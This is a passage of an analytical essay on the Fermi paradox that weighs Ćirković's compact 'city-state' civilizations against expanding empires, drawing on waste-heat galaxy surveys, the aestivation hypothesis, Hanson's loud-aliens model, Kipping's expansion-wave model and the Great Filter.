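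A civilization can still be hard to detect if it uses little energy. If it took only a millionth of its star's light, its waste heat would be very hard to pick out beside the star. If it drew a little energy from a black hole instead, there might be no star to reveal it. But such a civilization would not meet Ćirković's definition, which requires using all the energy of its home system. Staying compact also makes a civilization harder to notice from far away. Armstrong and Sandberg think we would be unlikely to notice a single shell in another galaxy, but much more likely to notice billions.

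### Expansion that is wide but faint

If low energy use can hide a civilization around one star, it can also hide one that has spread to others. Ivliev proposes such a hidden, spread-out civilization as a third option besides the bright empire and the civilization that stays home. He expects small probes that stay dormant for long periods, communicate rarely and copy themselves only within set limits. Most of the civilization's computing could remain in one place, with backups and observatories around other stars.

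Armstrong and Sandberg also think taking over the universe discreetly would be only slightly harder than doing it openly. Their probes fly directly to distant targets, so one or two rounds of copying could be enough. This leaves much less time for selection to favor the greediest settlers than in Hanson's "Burning the Cosmic Commons", where colonies spread in many short hops. This also weakens Ćirković's objection that expansion is wasteful.

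If civilizations can expand quietly, the silence is harder to interpret. Ćirković takes the absence of visible empires as weak support for city-states, but a thin network of probes across the Galaxy would look much the same from a distance. Searching the Solar System for traces may not distinguish the two either, because the network might have left something here, and so should Ćirković's city-states, which have monitoring probes.

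Ivliev gives four possible reasons why nobody has found such probes. Perhaps no sufficiently advanced civilization has arisen close enough to reach us, or such civilizations spread very sparsely. The probes may be here but too hard to detect, or some universal restraint may stop everyone from sending them. Ivliev prefers the first explanation because it requires no agreement among civilizations. Ćirković cannot use this explanation if he wants the Galaxy to contain many old city-states. Earth's atmosphere has shown detectable signs of life for some two billion years, so Earth should have interested anyone monitoring the Galaxy.

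He could reply that telescopes make a visit unnecessary, or that the probes are here and we have missed them. The second reply is plausible for now. Ćirković and Bradbury suggested that probes built for efficient computing would prefer the cold outskirts of the Solar System, such as the barely explored Kuiper Belt and the more distant Oort cloud of comets. A thorough search there that found nothing would count against both the monitoring city-state and Ivliev's quiet expansion.

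### Waiting for a colder universe

In their 2017 paper, Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković apply the limit on computation to the far future. The background radiation cools as the universe expands, and in about 1.4 trillion years it will fall below a floor of roughly 3 × 10⁻³⁰ K set by the expansion itself. A joule saved until then could power up to 10³⁰ times as many erasures as it can now. Their aestivation hypothesis, named after the way some animals sleep through hot summers, is that early civilizations are mostly inactive and are waiting for the universe to cool.

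The authors estimate that the mass-energy of the Earth alone could eventually power more computation than burning the entire observable universe would today, and they say stay-at-home civilizations might be common for this reason. In their hypothesis, however, civilizations first expand to control raw materials over a large volume, then become dormant. They write that civilizations that wait without expanding "would not provide an answer to the Fermi question," since the existence of patient civilizations does not rule out impatient ones that we could see.

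That is Hart's objection to explanations based on choice, made here in a paper that Ćirković co-wrote, and it applies equally to the city-state model. A footnote refers to Parkinson, whose containment scenario is one way around it. The aestivation hypothesis also involves a form of containment, in which sleeping civilizations leave machines on guard to stop others from wasting resources, for instance by banning self-copying probes. A single old civilization could then keep a large region quiet even if others there had different goals. But it would have to build something like an empire before it could enforce the ban. The hypothesis also assumes that nearly all goals benefit from more resources. This is the instrumental convergence thesis, which Ćirković's 2008 argument left unanswered.

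Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reject the reason for waiting. The energy needed to erase a bit depends on the temperature of the background radiation only if the computer has to dump its disorder there, and it can use other matter instead. If a civilization has a hot object and a cold one, an engine running on the heat that flows between them can clear the computer's memory and push the disorder into the cold object. The number of bits it can clear before the two objects reach the same temperature does not depend on how cold space is. The present universe is full of such temperature differences, so civilizations can use them now without giving up any later computation.

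According to Bennett and colleagues, a civilization gains from waiting only after it has taken control of all the matter it can reach and used up every such difference within it. Even inert matter is useful before then, because a civilization could build a container from it, trap some background radiation inside, and use that radiation as another place to store disorder. The cooling of the universe therefore gives a civilization an extra reason to take control of as much matter as possible.

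Bennett and colleagues use a simple model, and they warn that a more realistic treatment of cosmology might change what happens in the far future. Their basic point also qualifies the 2006 limit, which still applies to a shell that runs on starlight and radiates its heat into space. A civilization with plenty of cold matter has other places to put its entropy, and more matter lets it compute more. Ćirković allows a city-state to fetch resources from nearby systems, but the demand for matter that Bennett and colleagues describe extends beyond them.

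## What the empty sky shows, and what follows for the Great Filter

Ćirković also argues from observation. Astronomers have found no Type III civilization in any nearby galaxy, and he thinks the most plausible explanation is that very few paths of postbiological evolution lead to one. He relies on other galaxies partly because it is harder to believe that we are alone among the roughly 10¹¹ galaxies of the visible universe than that we are alone in the Milky Way. The Milky Way is also a biased sample, because humans would probably not be here to notice if an empire had filled it long ago.

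### Searches for galaxy-wide civilizations

In 2008 the evidence came from one small survey of 137 galaxies, described in *Placing a limit on star-fed Kardashev type III civilisations* (Annis 1999). A galaxy's mass determines how fast its stars move and, roughly, how much light they give off. A civilization that captured most of the light would not change the mass, so the galaxy would look too dim for the motion of its stars. According to *Starry Messages* (Carrigan 2010), Annis looked for galaxies that had lost more than 75% of their visible light and found none. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* reports his inference that a typical galaxy might need hundreds of billions of years to produce such a civilization, much longer than the universe's age of 13.8 billion years.

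Zackrisson and colleagues (2015), in *Extragalactic SETI*, applied the same idea to a larger set of disk galaxies. They found 11 that were at least four times too dim, but none looked like a strong candidate on closer inspection. They tentatively concluded that at most 0.3% of disk galaxies host a civilization of this kind.

In the third paper of the Ĝ series, Griffith and colleagues (2015) looked for the waste heat in about 100,000 galaxies, using data from the infrared satellite WISE. None turned more than 85% of its starlight into mid-infrared radiation, and only 50 were bright enough in the mid-infrared to be turning more than 50%. Natural dust also absorbs starlight and glows in the infrared, so even those 50 are not good evidence of engineering.

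Huang, Tao and Zhang (2026), in *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies*, set a ceiling on the waste heat from each of 19,617 galaxies by treating all its light at 12 or 22 micrometers as possible waste heat. The typical ceiling was about 2% of the starlight of a galaxy like ours. They concluded that at most 1 galaxy in 6,500 could host a civilization with very large waste heat. They also concluded that at most 0.016% of galaxies could host a civilization that turns at least 21% of a Milky Way's starlight into heat at 300 K. This second result is less secure because the calculation leaves out the 5% of galaxies whose infrared light is bright enough to hide such a civilization. Most of those galaxies are probably dusty, but the method cannot confirm that dust explains their infrared light.

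Curtis and colleagues (2026), in the fifth Ĝ paper, studied only 129 galaxies but modeled each one's stars, dust and central black hole, using measurements from the ultraviolet to the mid-infrared. They tested the method by adding artificial waste heat, equal to 0–50% of the starlight, to 1,419 copies of the data. In half of the elliptical galaxies, they could detect collectors that took 4–5% of the light. In spirals, which contain more glowing dust, the figure was about 20%. None of the real galaxies showed signs of a civilization. With 95% confidence, fewer than 2.6% of such galaxies host collectors that take a quarter of the starlight and radiate at 300 K. For collectors that take 5%, the limit is weaker, at 14.6%.

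These infrared searches could miss a cold civilization. Curtis and colleagues' limits apply only above 100 K, and a shell 100 AU from a Sun-like star would be at about 39 K. Annis's method works at any temperature, but only if the civilization takes most of its galaxy's light. Curtis and colleagues also describe a 2016 search by Brian Lacki, which covered roughly three million galaxies and found none completely enclosed by a screen only slightly warmer than the cosmic background. All of these searches could have missed an empire that took a quarter of its galaxy's light and radiated its waste heat at 39 K.

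Lacki (2025), in *Artificial Broadcasts as Galactic Populations*, found that at most about one in a million moderately large galaxies emits artificial radio waves at a Type III level. But an efficient civilization would have little reason to emit so much.

The infrared survey seems to have improved Ćirković's opinion of Kardashev's scale. In 2008 he called Type III an "irrelevant concept". In *Kardashev's Classification at 50+* (2015), he described the scale as one of the field's major theoretical tools and wrote that the survey had given new significance to its emphasis on detectability. The later view suits his argument better, since the absence of Type III civilizations could hardly be evidence for city-states if the concept were irrelevant.

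### Why the silence does not favor city-states over an empty universe

An observation supports one hypothesis over another only if it is more likely under the first. If advanced civilizations are common and some build empires, we would probably see an empire. We would see none if civilizations are common but all remain compact city-states, or if there are no other civilizations. The absence of visible empires is therefore evidence against empires, but it doesn't help us decide whether there are city-states or no other civilizations.

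Suppose someone gives a 40% probability to empires, 30% to city-states only and 30% to no civilizations. She thinks the chance of silence is 10% if there are empires and 100% otherwise. After searches find nothing, her probabilities should be about 6%, 47% and 47%. The city-state hypothesis has gained the "weak probabilistic support" that Ćirković claims, but the hypothesis of no civilizations has gained just as much. If she had started with 5% for city-states and 55% for no civilizations, she would end with about 8% and 86%.

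Haqq-Misra (2026) makes a similar point about search strategy in *Framing the Possibility Space for Technosignature Searches*. Some scientists think that aliens exist but that we would not recognize their technology, a possibility he illustrates with the work of Ćirković and Bradbury. Others think there may be nobody to find. He says the choice between these views depends on prior odds, which people can reasonably set differently. Ćirković also allows that too little time may have passed since galaxies formed for any Type III civilization to emerge.

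Searches within the Milky Way could do more to distinguish a Galaxy with city-states from an empty one. City-states that use all the energy of their home systems should glow in the infrared. Griffith and colleagues note that if Hart's reasoning is flawed, our Galaxy may contain many Type II civilizations, and a search here would be more likely to succeed. According to Curtis and colleagues, searches have already established that shells around individual stars are rare. The Galaxy could still contain quite a few city-states, since 1,000 of them among 100 billion stars would be one star in 100 million. But each further search that finds nothing favors an empty Galaxy over one with city-states of the kind Ćirković defines.

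### The non-exclusivity test

The non-exclusivity requirement puts a limit on how often civilizations can found empires. If *N* civilizations each have an independent chance *p* of founding an empire, the chance that none does is

(1 − *p*)^*N*

With 1,000 civilizations in the Galaxy, a 95% chance of silence requires *p* to be below about 1 in 20,000. The limit is roughly 0.05/*N*, so it falls as civilizations become more common. With only ten civilizations, *p* could be as high as 1 in 200, but then their rarity would explain much of the silence. If each of the 100,000 galaxies in the 2015 survey had produced 1,000 civilizations, a 95% chance of finding no empire would require *p* to be below 1 in 2 billion.

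Ćirković's best reply is a shared physical or economic cause. Let *q* be the probability that one exists and keeps every civilization compact. If it does not exist, they choose independently as before. The chance of silence is then

*q* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*)^*N*

With *q* at 30%, *p* at 1% and 1,000 civilizations, the chance of silence is about 30%, instead of 1 in 23,000. The reply therefore works if there is a good reason to believe in the cause.

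The cause has to affect civilizations with different bodies, politics and goals. It has to take effect before anyone launches a self-copying probe, and then keep restraining every group able to launch one for billions of years. Even 1 exception in 1,000 would probably produce an empire, so making expansion unattractive to most civilizations is not enough. Neither signal delay nor the loss of biological drives meets all these conditions.

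Corbet (2025), in *A Less Terrifying Universe?*, proposes a more universal cause, a ceiling that physics places on every civilization's technology. He suggests that civilizations may advance well beyond present-day Earth but never make another leap as large as harnessing electricity. He very roughly estimates 100,000 civilizations in the Galaxy, all far below Type II.

This would rule out empires, but also the advanced civilizations in Ćirković's city-state model. It might not rule out self-copying probes, which Corbet thinks could be fairly cheap because a civilization would need to launch only a few. He therefore adds that civilizations would fear losing control of their probes and would get bored after finding several others much like themselves. He concedes this may be the "weakest link" in his argument. Fear and boredom are motives, so they need to be nearly universal too.

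### Loud and quiet civilizations

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) divides civilizations into loud ones, which expand fast, last long and visibly change the space they occupy, and quiet ones, which lack at least one of these traits. By this definition, city-states are quiet.

Their argument starts from the timing of human existence. They assume that life has to pass several "hard steps", each of which usually takes much longer than a planet stays habitable. If there are *n* such steps, the chance of completing them all by time *t* grows as *t*^*n*. Planets that stay habitable for very long periods are therefore much more likely to produce advanced life, and most of it should appear far in the future. They calculate that more than 99% of it should appear after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no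 planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years.

Loud civilizations would explain why we are so early. They eventually fill the universe, so a species can see an empty sky only if it arises before they reach it. Hanson and colleagues fit a model with three quantities, which are the number of hard steps, the rate at which loud civilizations appear, and the speed at which they expand. They estimate that loud civilizations already control 40–50% of the universe. We don't see them because they expand at a large fraction of the speed of light, so the light from their territory reaches most places only shortly before they do. If this is right, the empty sky is weak evidence against distant empires, though nearby galaxies would still be unoccupied.

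The model also limits how common quiet civilizations can be. If each loud civilization begins as a quiet one, and each quiet one has a chance *p* of turning loud, then a smaller *p* means more quiet civilizations, because the model fixes the number of loud ones. Hanson and colleagues assume that quiet civilizations last a million years on average. For us to expect that even one other quiet civilization has ever existed in our Galaxy, *p* must be below about 1 in 10,000. For us to expect that one is active here now, *p* must be below about 1 in 10 million.

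Ćirković's city-states should last much longer than a million years, which makes the second requirement easier to meet. If they lasted a billion years, about 1,000 times as many would be active at any moment, and the limit would rise to around 1 in 10,000. But he would still need nearly all of them to stay quiet.

### How few launches would fill the universe

The astronomer David Kipping avoids the hard-steps assumption, which other researchers have challenged. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping 2026) models any process that spreads from galaxy to galaxy and stops new observers like us from arising where it has passed, such as self-copying probes that use up planets. The model's only inputs are the rate at which galaxies launch such waves, the speed of the waves, and the earliest date they can start. It also accounts for the expansion of the universe, which slows their progress.

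The fraction of galaxies that a wave has reached is

*f* = 1 − e^(−*X*)

where *X* is the expected number of independent launches, including the galaxy's own, that would have affected it by now. Half the universe is full when *X* is about 0.7, and 99.9% when *X* is about 6.9. Since *X* is proportional to the launch rate, a tenfold increase turns a half-full universe into an almost completely full one.

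If one galaxy in a million has ever launched an expansion wave, half the universe is full today, assuming that waves travel at a tenth of the speed of light and could start 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang. If the earliest possible start is 7.3 billion years after the Big Bang, filling half the universe by today takes one galaxy in 240,000. If waves travel at nearly the speed of light and could start at 4.5 billion years, one galaxy in a billion is enough. With 1,000 advanced civilizations per galaxy, one launch per million galaxies means that only one civilization in a billion ever launches a wave.

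Kipping also reviews ways to escape this result. He repeats the criticism that explanations requiring every civilization to behave alike commit a "monocultural fallacy". He cites Duncan Forgan's finding that probes designed to hunt other probes would generally not reduce their numbers much. That is a problem for the containment scenario if city-states rely on hunter probes.

Our existence does not show that waves are rare, because we could have arisen only in a place they had not reached. Kipping considers two ways to reason about this. Under the self-sampling assumption, we treat ourselves as a random pick from the observers who actually exist. Those observers all live in untouched regions, whether such regions are common or rare, so we learn little from our existence about how common waves are. The self-indication assumption gives more weight to possible universes with more observers. A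 high launch rate suggests that civilizations arise often, but too many launches leave no room for new civilizations. In Kipping's model, the number of observers peaks when about 63% of the universe is full.

He adds that the self-indication assumption favors a crowded universe, which is hard to reconcile with the silence unless something suppresses observers, as waves of probes could. City-states could also explain the silence, since a universe could contain many of them without our noticing. But almost all of them would still have to refrain from launching probes.

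### Whether staying compact is a Great Filter

Ćirković concludes that most talk of a Great Filter is misplaced. In his view, the filter removes only paths that lead to empires, and these are a small share of all paths, so the absence of Type III civilizations is "neither good nor bad sign" for humanity. But under Hanson's definition, a civilization passes the filter only if it expands. If almost every civilization chooses to stay compact, that choice is part of the filter, even though it harms nobody.

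This changes what the silence implies about survival. Suppose the Galaxy has 10 billion suitable planets and one in a million produces a civilization like ours, which makes 10,000 civilizations. Let *s* be the chance that such a civilization survives to become advanced, and *x* the chance that an advanced one founds an empire. For a 95% chance of no empires, *s* × *x* must be below about 5 × 10⁻⁶. If every survivor founds an empire, at most about 1 civilization in 200,000 survives, and our own chances would be very poor. If only 1 survivor in 100,000 founds an empire, half of all civilizations could survive.

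The same reasoning weakens the case for dreading the discovery of alien life. If life is common, some step after its origin must be very unlikely, and the worry is that this step is surviving the dangers ahead of us. Ćirković is right that such a discovery need not depress us, because the unlikely step could instead be the decision to expand.

However, "neither good nor bad" is too strong. Unless we already know that *x* is tiny, the silence raises the probability of both early extinction and restraint. Ćirković himself suggests that totalitarianism could explain part of the silence if it is more common than we usually assume. In that case, the silence would be a bad sign even if no civilization had died out.

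Hanson and colleagues write that very low values of *p* "would bode badly for humanity's future." Their *p* combines survival and expansion, so it does not distinguish a civilization that destroys itself from one that flourishes at home for a billion years. Whether a low value is bad news depends on which of these is typical, and on how much expansion matters.

It matters enormously to some people. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Nick Bostrom argued that delaying the settlement of space loses a great deal, because the unused resources could have supported a vast number of worthwhile lives. Ćirković cites the paper when discussing the importance of early decisions but does not answer this argument. By Bostrom's count, a city-state that thrives around one star gives up the Galaxy's other 100 billion or so, and everything beyond. Extinction would add only one more star to the loss. Greater efficiency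 does not help much, since an empire could use each of its stars just as efficiently. People who care about how well lives go, but not about how many there are, have less reason to regret the unused stars.

If a shared cause is strong enough to hold back all but 1 in 20,000 civilizations, it will probably hold back humanity too. That would weaken a hope that someone who shares Bostrom's view might have: that other civilizations stayed home by choice and humanity will choose differently, with almost every star still available.
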